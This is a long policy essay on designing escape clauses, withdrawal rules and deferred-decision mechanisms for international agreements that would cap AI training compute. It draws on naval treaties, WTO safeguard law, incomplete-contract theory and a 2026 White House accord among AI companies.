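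The naval treaties of the 1930s support this second explanation, since their negotiators did include escapes but handled lasting gains differently. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 (text on Papers Past, a New Zealand archive) let a country exceed its limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened its security. The country had to tell the others how much it would build and why, and they could then increase their own fleets in proportion. The 1936 treaty, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, let a country at war suspend any of its obligations, with talks after the war on when they should resume. But if an outsider built an oversized ship, which would last for years, each party could, after three months of consultation, depart from the limits for the rest of the treaty's life.

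The right to match can partly replace a price for escaping. If the rival can match an escape at once, a country that escapes gets 2 rather than 5 or 14, so it has no reason to escape unless the outsider has already made limiting together worth less than 2. Matching was feasible for ships because a warship took years to build after its keel was laid, which gave the others time to respond. A training run may take only months, so a country would have to announce it before starting, and its rival would need chips and data centres ready to follow.

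## Other ways to design an escape, and the record in trade

A fixed price keeps a country from using an escape clause every year, but other rules can do that too. An agreement can make the country prove its reason, make it wait before it escapes again, or set the limit so loosely that it seldom needs to escape. Trade agreements contain all of these rules. Governments have operated under them for more than seventy years, first under GATT and since 1995 under the World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over GATT's rules.

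### Proving the reason or loosening the limit

Tariff limits in trade agreements are ceilings. A government that has promised to charge no more than 30% on imported shoes may charge 10% this year and 30% next year without permission. To go above 30%, it has to hold an investigation and show that imports are seriously harming its shoe industry. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, worked out when a high ceiling is a better source of flexibility than an investigation.

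As in Rosendorff and Milner's model, political pressure on each government varies in theirs, and its partners cannot see it. But a government can pay a cost, c, for an investigation that reveals the pressure to everyone. The agreement then lets it set the tariff that is best for the two countries jointly. A high tariff ceiling saves the cost of investigating, but the government will also use it to set higher tariffs in ordinary years, which harms its partner.

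Here is a simplified version for a limit on AI training, with invented numbers. One year in ten, a country has a surprise, and its using extra compute that year would make the two countries together 10 better off. In an ordinary year, it would still use extra compute if it could, but the two countries together would lose H because the harm to the rival exceeds the country's own gain. An investigation costs 4.

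| Rule | Average loss per year | If H is 0.2 | If H is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight limit, no exceptions | 0.1 × 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Tight limit, exception after an investigation | 0.1 × 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Loose limit | 0.9 × H | 0.18 | 2.7 |

An investigation is well worth its cost when extra compute does a lot of harm, but it wastes money when the harm is small, and the loose limit is best then. If an investigation cost 12, it would never be worth holding, and the countries would have to choose between a loose limit and a rigid one.

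Beshkar and Bond prove that as investigations become cheaper, the best tariff ceiling falls or stays the same. They also prove, but only for an importer smaller than its trading partner, that the more a country's tariffs can hurt others, the lower its ceiling should be and the more often it should go through an investigation.

The agreement should also rule out some exceptions that a country would pay to have investigated. Suppose extra compute is worth 7 to the country and harms its rival by 4, and an investigation costs 4. The country would gain 3 after paying for the investigation, but the two countries together would lose 1. Beshkar and Bond compare this limit with the WTO's requirement that the injury to an industry be "serious".

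WTO members' tariffs fit the theory fairly well. In 2007 governments charged less than their ceilings on 54% of product lines, though these lines accounted for only 22% of imports. Tariffs were 14 to 30 percentage points less likely to be below the ceiling in markets where the importing country has a lot of influence on world prices (the 95th percentile) than in markets where it has little (the 5th). Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, the chance that a government had used a safeguard, the WTO's name for a temporary barrier under the escape clause, rose from 0.2% to 0.7% on one measure of influence and from 0.05% to 1% on another.

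An AI agreement could likewise set a loose limit for a country whose laboratories are years behind, and tight limits with investigations for the leaders. It would need a rule to stop a leading company from moving its training runs to the country with the loose limit.

The model assumes that an investigation always finds the truth. That is a strong assumption for AI, but a country that wants an exception has a reason to demonstrate the surprise. It may be unable to do so, though, if the surprising system belongs to its rival and the country can't run it.

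### When nobody can check the reason

Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, asked whether an escape clause is useful when each government's pressures stay private because no investigation is possible, and there is no outside enforcer. Their argument also applies when partners can see that a government is under pressure but can't verify how much.

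An escape clause is worthless if a government gives up nothing by using it. Suppose the ceiling is 10 in normal years and 14 in exceptional ones. Any government that wants to go above 10 will say the year is exceptional, so the real ceiling is always 14. Bagwell and Staiger prove that two such ceilings can never do better than the best single one. They then look at three ways to prevent overuse by making governments give something up when they use the clause.

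One design requires a government that escapes to charge exactly the higher tariff, which is more than a government under mild pressure wants. This would be perverse for compute, because a country that needed slightly more than its limit would have to train a much larger model than it wanted.

**A payment that grows with the escape.** In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a country pays the same for a small escape as for a large one, so once it has paid, it has no reason to hold back. Bagwell and Staiger let the payment to the partner depend on the tariff. If governments are patient enough, they can reach the jointly best tariffs whatever the pressure. In an AI agreement, if each extra unit of compute does 3 of harm to the rival and the country pays 3 for it, the country will use only the units that are worth more than 3 to it. The negotiators would have to estimate that harm when they sign.

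An escape clause can require a wait between uses. Under WTO rules, a government that has protected an industry for some years must then leave it unprotected for the same number of years. A government that escapes now therefore gives up an option it may need more later.

In the game from the last section, a two-year wait after each escape is long enough to stop countries from escaping in ordinary years, but a one-year wait is not. With a discount factor of 0.8, escaping gains a country 1 in an ordinary year and 10 in a surprise year, which comes one year in ten. (This ignores the small chance that both countries escape at once.) If a country must sit out one year after each escape, escaping in an ordinary year loses it about 0.74 in gains from later escapes. That is less than the 1 it gains, so it escapes whenever the rules allow. If it must sit out two years, the loss is about 1.26, so it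 escapes only in surprise years.

The weakness of a two-year wait between escapes is the 19% chance of another surprise before it ends. The country would then have to keep to the agreement anyway or break it. Breaking it would gain the country 10, roughly what the agreement's whole future is worth to it. If the country could pay to escape instead, it would pay again. A wait also doesn't deter a country that expects a single escape to give it a lasting lead.

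Bagwell and Staiger's proof that a wait improves on a single ceiling covers only the case in which the higher ceiling is just above the lower one, governments are patient, and mild and strong pressures are about equally likely.

They also show that impatient governments may need a looser ceiling to have one at all. Raising the ceiling slightly from its best level leaves the countries almost as well off but noticeably reduces what a government under heavy pressure would gain by cheating. Governments that expect the AI race to be over in a few years may have to accept a looser ceiling. If they are too impatient, there may be no ceiling they would all respect.

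### Free, but with reasons

An agreement can also let a country escape without compensating the other parties, as long as it can justify doing so. In *Making and Bending International Rules* (2016), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc argues that escape provisions in trade law exist "to identify valid necessity", as in the biblical story of David, who ate consecrated bread because he was hungry. Pelc doubts that the provisions do much to control what a government does during an emergency, beyond making it notify the other parties.

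Rosendorff and Milner think that what a government gives up by using an escape matters most, and their main evidence is how seldom governments used Article XIX, GATT's escape clause. They count 150 uses from 1950 to 1994, although their yearly averages add up to nearly 170. Governments brought more than two thousand antidumping cases from 1970 on. Antidumping duties are tariffs on goods that a foreign firm sells below what the rules count as fair value. A government that imposes them owes no compensation, whereas one that used Article XIX had to offer compensation or accept retaliation.

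Pelc's *Seeking Escape* (2009) found that governments commonly paid compensation only in the 1950s. For most of the period, then, governments seldom paid for using the escape clause, yet they still seldom used it. This is evidence against the view that an escape clause works only if using it is costly.

Rosendorff and Milner have a partial answer. The threat of retaliation can deter a government even if it never pays anything. Many governments also turned to "voluntary" export restraints, under which the exporting country limited its own sales. This let the exporting country's firms charge more for what they did sell, so the importing country was paying compensation in another form. But as Rosendorff and Milner acknowledge, their comparison with antidumping is flawed because Article XIX also required the strictest proof of injury. We can't tell from the counts whether governments avoided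 Article XIX because of the compensation or because of the proof it required.

A better test came in 1995, when the WTO took away exporters' right to retaliate during the first three years of a safeguard and banned voluntary export restraints. Governments had used the escape clause a little over three times a year under GATT. Beshkar and Bond's data contain 96 cases from 1996 to 2009 in which a government adopted a safeguard for at least some products, or about seven a year. Use roughly doubled, as Rosendorff and Milner would predict, but membership had also grown and the ban had removed the main alternative.

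The clause didn't become routine, however. Governments opened a record 34 safeguard investigations in 2002, 30 in 2019 and 23 in 2020, according to Opportimes. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026) gives 4, 12, 16 and 14 for 2022 to 2025, and 21 for 2026 by June, a pace that would break the record. By comparison, governments opened about 32 trade investigations of all kinds a month in the year to October 2025, according to a WTO monitoring report. Safeguards are still rare, although governments can now generally use them for three years without facing retaliation. The threat of retaliation seems to have mattered, but something else is holding governments back, most likely the waiting rule and the need to give reasons.

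### The legal test of a surprise

To use the escape in Article XIX, a government must show, among other things, that imports surged "as a result of unforeseen developments". Outside bodies have been ruling on that phrase since 1951. In the first case, Czechoslovakia complained that the United States had withdrawn a tariff cut on women's fur felt hats. Imports had soared after fashion moved towards velours and other special finishes. The panel accepted that American negotiators, though they knew fashions change, could not reasonably have foreseen such a large and lasting shift, and found for the United States.

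This is close to the problem with AI, where everybody expects progress and people disagree about how much of it was surprising.

In 1999 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, ruled in a dispute over Argentine footwear that "unforeseen" means unexpected, which is easier to prove than "unforeseeable". A government must still demonstrate as a matter of fact that the events were unexpected. Zhou and Fang (2023), in *‘Unforeseen Developments’ Before and After US*, reviewed the cases that followed. A government has to name the events, explain why negotiators didn't expect them, and show how they led to the rise in imports. It must do this in the report it publishes when it decides to act, and it can't fill the gaps later before the judges.

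The US steel case of 2003 shows how governments fail the test. The United States blamed rising imports on the Asian financial crisis, the collapse of the Soviet Union, a strong dollar and its own strong economy. The panel agreed that American negotiators could not have foreseen this combination in 1994, but the United States lost because it had not shown how these events raised imports of each particular steel product it was protecting. When Zhou and Fang wrote, only the United States had ever passed the test at the WTO, in a 2021 ruling on solar panels, and they argue that the panel in that case lowered the standard.

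An AI agreement could avoid part of this difficulty by recording what the parties expect, such as how fast AI's hacking abilities will grow. A panel could then compare a new model with that forecast instead of guessing what the negotiators had in mind. Estimates as uncertain as Epoch AI's for Claude Mythos Preview would still cause arguments. The steel case also suggests that proving a development was unexpected is not enough. A country that wanted a bigger training run because attackers had become more capable would also have to show why it couldn't defend itself with the models it already had.

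Rulings also come late. Turkey challenged the European Union's steel safeguards in 2020, and the WTO adopted a ruling in May 2022 that the EU had not properly explained how unforeseen developments caused the rise in imports. Crowell & Moring's *EU Steel Safeguards Found to Be WTO Inconsistent* (2022) reports that the European Commission then moved to amend the measure. A country that escaped from a compute limit could finish several training runs in two years. A losing country may also be able to avoid a final ruling by appealing. India appealed against a 2018 decision on its steel safeguards, but the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it.

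Governments can also bypass an escape clause by invoking a security exception. World Trade Scanner's *Steel Trade Wars Debated in WTO* reports that at a WTO committee meeting in April 2026, the United States said its tariffs rested on GATT's national security exception and were not safeguards, while India said they looked like safeguards. If an AI agreement had a demanding escape clause and a vague security exception, governments would probably use the exception to respond to most surprises.

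### Four clauses for a limit on training compute

Suppose two countries agree that no training run may use more than 10²⁵ operations. Each design gives them a different clause.

| Design | Clause | What the verifier must establish | Must anyone prove a surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified reason | A country may train one model with up to 10²⁶ operations once inspectors confirm that an AI system built elsewhere can break into hardened networks unaided. | That such a system exists, and how much compute the country then uses | Yes, before the run |
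| Loose limit | The limit is 3 × 10²⁵ operations instead, with no exceptions. | How much compute each run uses | No |
| Private reason and a wait | A country may announce a run of up to 10²⁶ operations without giving a reason, but not another for two years. | How much compute the run uses, and when the country last escaped | No |
| Published reason, no payment | A country may train with up to 10²⁶ operations if it first publishes evidence of a development that the parties did not expect when they signed. A panel may review the evidence. | That the development happened, was unexpected and made the run necessary | Yes, but perhaps only after the run |

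Neither the loose limit nor the waiting rule requires proof that a capability surprise occurred. The loose limit looks safer for training, because under the waiting rule both countries could use their free escape in the first year to train the strongest model possible. A wait, like a price, is better suited to temporary uses of an existing model.

The verified clause protects best against invented surprises, but inspection takes time, and attackers would not wait for it. The clause with published reasons is faster, but its effect depends on how much a government minds losing an argument in public a year or two later.

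All four clauses can only loosen the limit. But the surprise may be that developers have learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the limit is already too high. A country is free to train below its ceiling, but it has little reason to do so alone. Beshkar and Bond suggest that other kinds of agreement might need investigations at both ends of the range, and they leave that case to later work. With AI, the country under investigation would then be the one that wanted to hide its surprise.

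## Leaving the question open and settling who decides

Negotiators can write an escape clause only if they know beforehand what a country will need to do in a surprise year, such as train one larger model, and often they won't know. The solution in incomplete contract theory is to leave the matter open and agree on who will decide it when the time comes.

### The right to decide

In Grossman and Hart's 1986 theory, the owner of an asset holds the control right over it, which is the right to decide every use that no contract covers. The power plant beside the coal mine didn't buy a boiler that cost 30 and saved 50, because the mine could hold out for half of the saving. If the plant owned the mine, it could order clean coal, keep the whole 50 and gain 20.

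But the mine's former owner, who would now work for the plant, would have less reason to make an effort. Suppose he could spend 10 to find a cheaper way to dig that would save 16. As the owner he would keep the 16. As an employee he would have to bargain for a share, and half of 16 doesn't cover his 10, so he wouldn't spend it and a gain of 6 would be lost. The plant should still own the mine, because its investment is worth more, and it can compensate the old owner in the purchase price.

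In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992), Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton let the right to decide pass from one party to the other. An entrepreneur with no money raises funds from an investor. Later somebody must choose what the firm does next, but the two can't describe the options when they sign. They can agree on a verifiable signal, such as the firm's profit, that partly indicates the state of the world. When their interests conflict, the best contract may let the entrepreneur decide after a good signal and the investor after a bad one. Ordinary loans work much like this, since the owners run a company while it pays its debts and its creditors gain control if it defaults.

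Suppose a developer gains 10 by releasing a model. Its partner loses 2 if the model is safe and 30 if it is dangerous, and the two cases are equally likely. Both companies will know which is true but won't be able to prove it. If the developer decides, it always releases the model, and together they lose 6 on average. If the partner decides, it never allows a release, and they gain nothing. Now suppose the developer decides if the model passes an agreed test, and the partner decides if it fails. If the test is right 90% of the time, together they gain 2.6 on average. The test has to be right more than about 71% of the time to beat leaving every decision to the partner.

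In this example, a contract that tied the release to the test result would work just as well as a control right. A control right is better when the useful options are ones that nobody listed at signing, such as releasing the model only to hospitals. Who holds the right matters less if the parties can pay each other. A developer with a safe model could offer the partner 6 to drop its objection. Aghion and Bolton's entrepreneur has no money for such offers. Governments have the money, but few could defend paying a rival for permission to release a model.

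### Ruling options out

Sometimes neither side will let the other decide. *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (Hart and Moore, 2004) studies contracts that let neither party decide alone. The parties list outcomes, promise never to consider any others, and later bargain over the list. Either can refuse to trade, and no outsider can tell which of them did. For example, a concert promoter and a pianist might fix the fee a year ahead and leave the choice of pieces open.

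Deciding how long to make the list is hard. In one example, a buyer needs an item that will be worth 20 to it, but only if the buyer first spends money adapting its business. The seller's cost will be either 10 or 16, with equal chances. Both parties will know the cost, but neither can prove it. When they bargain, they split the gain evenly if the list allows that.

| Contract | Price if the cost is 10 | Price if the cost is 16 | Buyer's average gain before its investment | Joint average gain before the investment |
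|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price, 10 | 10 | No trade | 5 | 5 |
| Any price from 10 to 16 | 15 | 16 | 4.5 | 7 |
| No contract | 15 | 18 | 3.5 | 7 |

With a single price, the parties have nothing to argue about, but a seller whose cost is 16 won't supply, so they lose a worthwhile trade half the time. With a range of prices, they always trade, but a seller whose cost is 10 holds out for 15.

The range is therefore the better contract if adapting costs the buyer up to 4.5. Between 4.5 and 5, the buyer won't invest under the range alone. Above 5 it won't invest at all, although the project is worth doing up to 7. A contract can also combine the range with a single price. If adapting costs 4.8, the best contract uses the single price 60% of the time. In a five-year agreement, for example, the price might stay fixed for three years and be open to bargaining for two.

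Hart and Moore find that fixing the price is generally more important than fixing what the seller supplies, because the parties' interests in the price are directly opposed, while both gain something from a good choice of what is supplied. Sometimes they should fix both. In the main example, the seller supplies a programme of music, and the best programme turns out to be either Bach or Shostakovich. The parties may still settle on Mozart in advance, though it is never the ideal choice, because doing so leaves them nothing to haggle over.

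Two countries could use both ideas. Their interests are directly opposed on how to divide the permitted compute, so they should fix the shares when they sign. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this for battleships, allowing Britain and the United States 5 tons each for every 3 of Japan's. The countries' interests are closer on how inspectors should test a model, so they can settle that later. A moderate cap on compute may be like Mozart in the earlier example, too tight in some years and too loose in others. A country that has to close laboratories it can't easily reopen is like the buyer with a high cost of adapting, and needs the tighter kind of agreement.

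This depends on the parties sticking to their list. If the price is 10 and the seller's cost is 16, both would gain by agreeing on 18. But if the seller expects the buyer to give way in that case, it will also hold out for a higher price when its cost is 10, and the outcome is again the one in the bottom row of the table. Two governments can always sign a new agreement, so an option stays off their list only as long as reopening the subject is slow or politically embarrassing.

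### Who judges that something extraordinary has happened

A country that dislikes how the later talks are going may want to leave the agreement. Treaties differ on when it can leave and whose judgment decides this.

| Provision | Ground | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Article X | "Extraordinary events" that endanger a country's supreme interests | The country that wants to leave | Withdrawal after three months' notice |
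| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, Article XV | The same | The country that wants to leave | Withdrawal after six months' notice |
| Washington Naval Treaty, Article XXI | A change of circumstances that affects a country's naval security | The country that asks for a conference | A conference, with changes only by mutual agreement |
| Washington Naval Treaty, Article XXI | "Possible technical and scientific developments" | Nobody, because the date is fixed | A conference after eight years |
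| Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Article 62 | An unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances | The country that claims it, though others may object | Withdrawal or suspension, if the claim stands |

Under the NPT and ABM clauses, a country that wants to leave must name the events behind its decision but doesn't have to convince anyone. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush argued that it hindered defences against missiles from terrorists and "rogue" governments. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed it.

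North Korea's departure from the NPT was much messier. It gave notice in 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, blaming American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It claimed it needed only the one remaining day of notice. Finke notes that many members don't recognise the withdrawal and that the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty.

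The clause let North Korea judge the events for itself, and nobody had the right to decide whether it had used the clause properly. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, and the NPT's members have never settled whether it still belongs to the treaty. A panel with the power to rule might have settled the legal question, but it could not have stopped the test. The notice period at least gives the other members time to respond, if the departing country respects it.

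The Washington treaty scheduled its review conference in advance, so the parties did not have to argue about whether technology had changed enough to justify one. But the conference was not due until 1931, and it could change the treaty only with every party's consent. The powers met sooner, in London in 1930. Japan gave notice of termination at the end of 1934, and the treaty expired two years later.

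An agreement to hold talks can also leave countries disputing what they may do in the meantime. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that if anyone invented missile defences based on new physical principles, they would discuss specific limits on them. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted space-based defences, argued that until the two sides agreed on limits, it could develop and test such systems and only deployment was forbidden. Several senators insisted that the 1972 treaty also banned testing them in space. An AI agreement that provides for talks about new kinds of system should therefore specify what countries may do with those systems until the talks end.

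Article 62 is a fallback for treaties that have no suitable clause. A country can invoke it only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms what it still has to do. A country can't rely on a change caused by its own breach, so a government that made a breakthrough in a forbidden training run couldn't use the breakthrough as its excuse. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* cites legal scholarship that found no case of a court accepting a claim under Article 62 and no clear example of one succeeding in diplomacy.

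In the 1990s, Hungary wanted to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, and one of its arguments was that environmental knowledge had advanced. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that such advances were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty had provisions for taking them into account. This reasoning would make it harder for a country to leave an AI agreement by citing a surprising advance in capabilities, because AI progress is widely expected. A clause providing for later talks would weaken the country's case further.

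It is also unclear who would hear the case. The Vienna Convention gives other members at least three months to object, except in urgent cases, and an unresolved dispute can go to conciliators, whose report is not binding. The United States has never ratified the convention, and China joined with a reservation to the article on settling such disputes, so neither could force the other even into conciliation.

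### A five-year term and four months' notice

None of the nine weapons and environmental agreements that Finke surveyed sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mainly deal with countries that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. These agreements therefore give negotiators of a cap on training compute no model for deciding when the danger has passed.

Finke recommends a five-year term during which the countries would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover loss of human control over AI systems, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the countries couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The proposal borrows from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which countries committed themselves mainly to research,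 and binding limits followed two years later. Finke would set the limits from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later, by which time the countries may have found conditions that are both accurate and easy to verify.

Each country could also withdraw after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke considers an outsider that has been well behind, buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins to build a data centre. The members would need to be free of the agreement in time to stay ahead. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction started would be free when the outsider was ready. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. If no outsider could build such systems, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

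The figure holds up only in some cases. Suppose the members notice the outsider's plans one month after it begins.

| What the outsider needs | Months until it can train | When a member is free to respond |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre, built at record speed | 4 | 1 month late |
| A gigawatt data centre, on the fastest current plan | 12 | 7 months early |
| Only a better training method for chips it already runs | 0 | 5 months late |

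The bottom row is the capability surprise, where even a one-month notice period would be too long. Finke also assumes that the members can't reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power. Better monitoring of chips would give them more warning.

The other members, however, need a long notice period. A country that has dismantled its largest data centres might need a year to rebuild them, so a partner that left on four months' notice would have an eight-month head start. The agreement could use Aghion and Bolton's idea and let a verifiable signal set the period. Notice might last four months if inspectors confirm that an outsider is building a site big enough to match the cap, and twelve months otherwise.

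### Legal tools for deciding later

O'Keefe, who later proposed the Windfall Clause, reviews five legal tools for putting off a decision while still binding the parties. The simplest is an option. A landowner might accept $100 to keep an offer to sell at $5,000 open for thirty days. An AI company could similarly pay a developer for the right to license the developer's next model at a set price, then decide whether to license it after seeing what it can do.

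Courts sometimes excuse a party when events make its promise impracticable or pointless, but these excuses are limited. In a standard legal illustration, a shipper agrees to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a flat rate, and then war closes the Suez Canal. The shipper still has to deliver, even though the voyage grows from 10,000 miles to 13,000. A company would probably also have to keep a safety promise if an unexpected event only made it much more expensive.

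Parties can also write a loose standard, such as "best efforts", and leave its exact meaning for later. An American court refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a new contract, because it had no standard for judging those efforts. Another court enforced a promise to market books with due professional skill, because it could judge the marketing by normal publishing practice. AI safety has few settled practices, so a bare promise to use best efforts to agree on new limits might be unenforceable.

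Renegotiation clauses have a similar weakness. In a dispute between Kuwait and an oil company, a tribunal held that a duty to negotiate is not a duty to agree. The parties are more likely to agree if the clause states the aim of the talks. A 1994 model agreement for oil exploration in Qatar, for example, requires the parties to preserve the contract's "economic equilibrium" if new laws upset it. A licence for an AI model could likewise require the parties to restore the original split of profits after an unforeseen event.

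Third parties are best suited to handling a capability surprise. Large construction projects often have a dispute board, usually three experts who follow the work from the start. The parties can agree that a board's ruling binds them until an arbitrator or court reviews it, which gives them a quick answer that can be corrected later. If they prefer to appoint an expert once a dispute arises, the contract should name a body that will choose one. Anyone named at signing may have died or developed a conflict of interest by then, and an English court has no power to appoint a replacement. The panel that was to verify AGI for Microsoft and OpenAI would have depended on details like these.

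### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed on four commitments but, Stan reports, set no dates for them. They settled the deadlines for auditors and minimum standards only on 3 December, at a meeting with the government's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, the day the standards are due.

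These agreements set deadlines but leave most of their content open. The companies hire the auditors and use their own internal standards, so they seem to hold nearly all the control rights. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the September terms as "police yourselves". In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has an interest in strict rules on who may provide them, but the question is fair, because a company could meet every deadline with a friendly auditor and undemanding standards.

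The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor can check that only if the company has recorded what it expected. Otherwise the company can decide afterwards that nothing surprising happened.

Agreeing later also takes time. The standards are due four months after the signing. At the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February, AI's hacking abilities would grow by about 80% in that time.

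The government's leverage is the possibility of a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. If the companies believe it might, they have a reason to choose standards that officials will accept. The possible law works like the disagreement outcome in Hart and Moore's bargaining, where what each side gets depends on what happens if they fail to agree.

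### When the stronger party decides

That dependence is the main objection to leaving things open. If countries postpone the hard questions, the one that is stronger when they come up may get its way. A strong country may also secure, at the outset, the right to decide them. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, point out that the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council give large members more votes and effective vetoes. Five of the eight case studies they reviewed supported the idea that countries choose more flexible agreements when they are less certain about the state of the world, and none contradicted it. But they conceded that their framework needed a fuller analysis of power.

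The United States and China would probably demand vetoes in Finke's new organisation. Finke suggests that a subset of members could relax the limits if unanimity proves too hard, and the strongest countries would expect to be in that subset.

Part of the reply is that an agreement without the strongest country may be worth little. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of German factories that pollute a river flowing into the Netherlands. The Dutch gain nothing by keeping Germany out of an agreement, and Germany won't join one that only threatens it with sanctions, so the Dutch may have to pay for cleaner water. Countries that lag in AI are in a similar position, and may have to give the leaders a share of control to get them to join.

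The weaker side can also limit what it will have to concede later. In Hart and Moore's example, a contract that ruled out prices above 16 saved the buyer 2 whenever the seller's cost was high. A treaty could similarly rule out any change to a country's share of the permitted compute, whatever else the parties reopen.

O'Keefe worries about a country whose bargaining position improves after it signs, and suggests choosing what happens if talks fail so as to cancel that advantage. Suppose limits on AI are worth 4 a year to each of two countries, and then a surprise means that life without limits would be worth 6 a year to A and 1 to B. The limits are still worth more in total, 8 compared with 7, so the countries will keep them and split the gain of 1 evenly.

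| If the talks fail | A gets without a deal | B gets without a deal | A gets after bargaining | B gets after bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limits end | 6 | 1 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| The limits continue | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The limits end and A pays B 2.5 a year | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |

Under Finke's proposal, the limits end if the countries can't agree to extend them, so A could make B pay heavily for an extension. Continuing the limits would protect B completely on paper, but no court could make A comply. The payment is more practical if a third country already holds A's money. Its weakness is that the countries must set the amount when they sign. If having no limits turned out to be worth 7 a year to A instead of 6, a payment of 2.5 would leave B with 3.5 after bargaining, and the countries would gain nothing by keeping the limits.

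A rule that restores the balance of power that existed when an agreement was signed also preserves whatever was unfair about that balance. O'Keefe cites concessions that foreign companies obtained in colonies on terms that heavily favoured the companies. Newly independent governments later used their stronger position to renegotiate these concessions, and regarded this as a legitimate part of decolonisation. A country that is far behind in AI today might reasonably refuse to sign an agreement that permanently fixed its share of compute.
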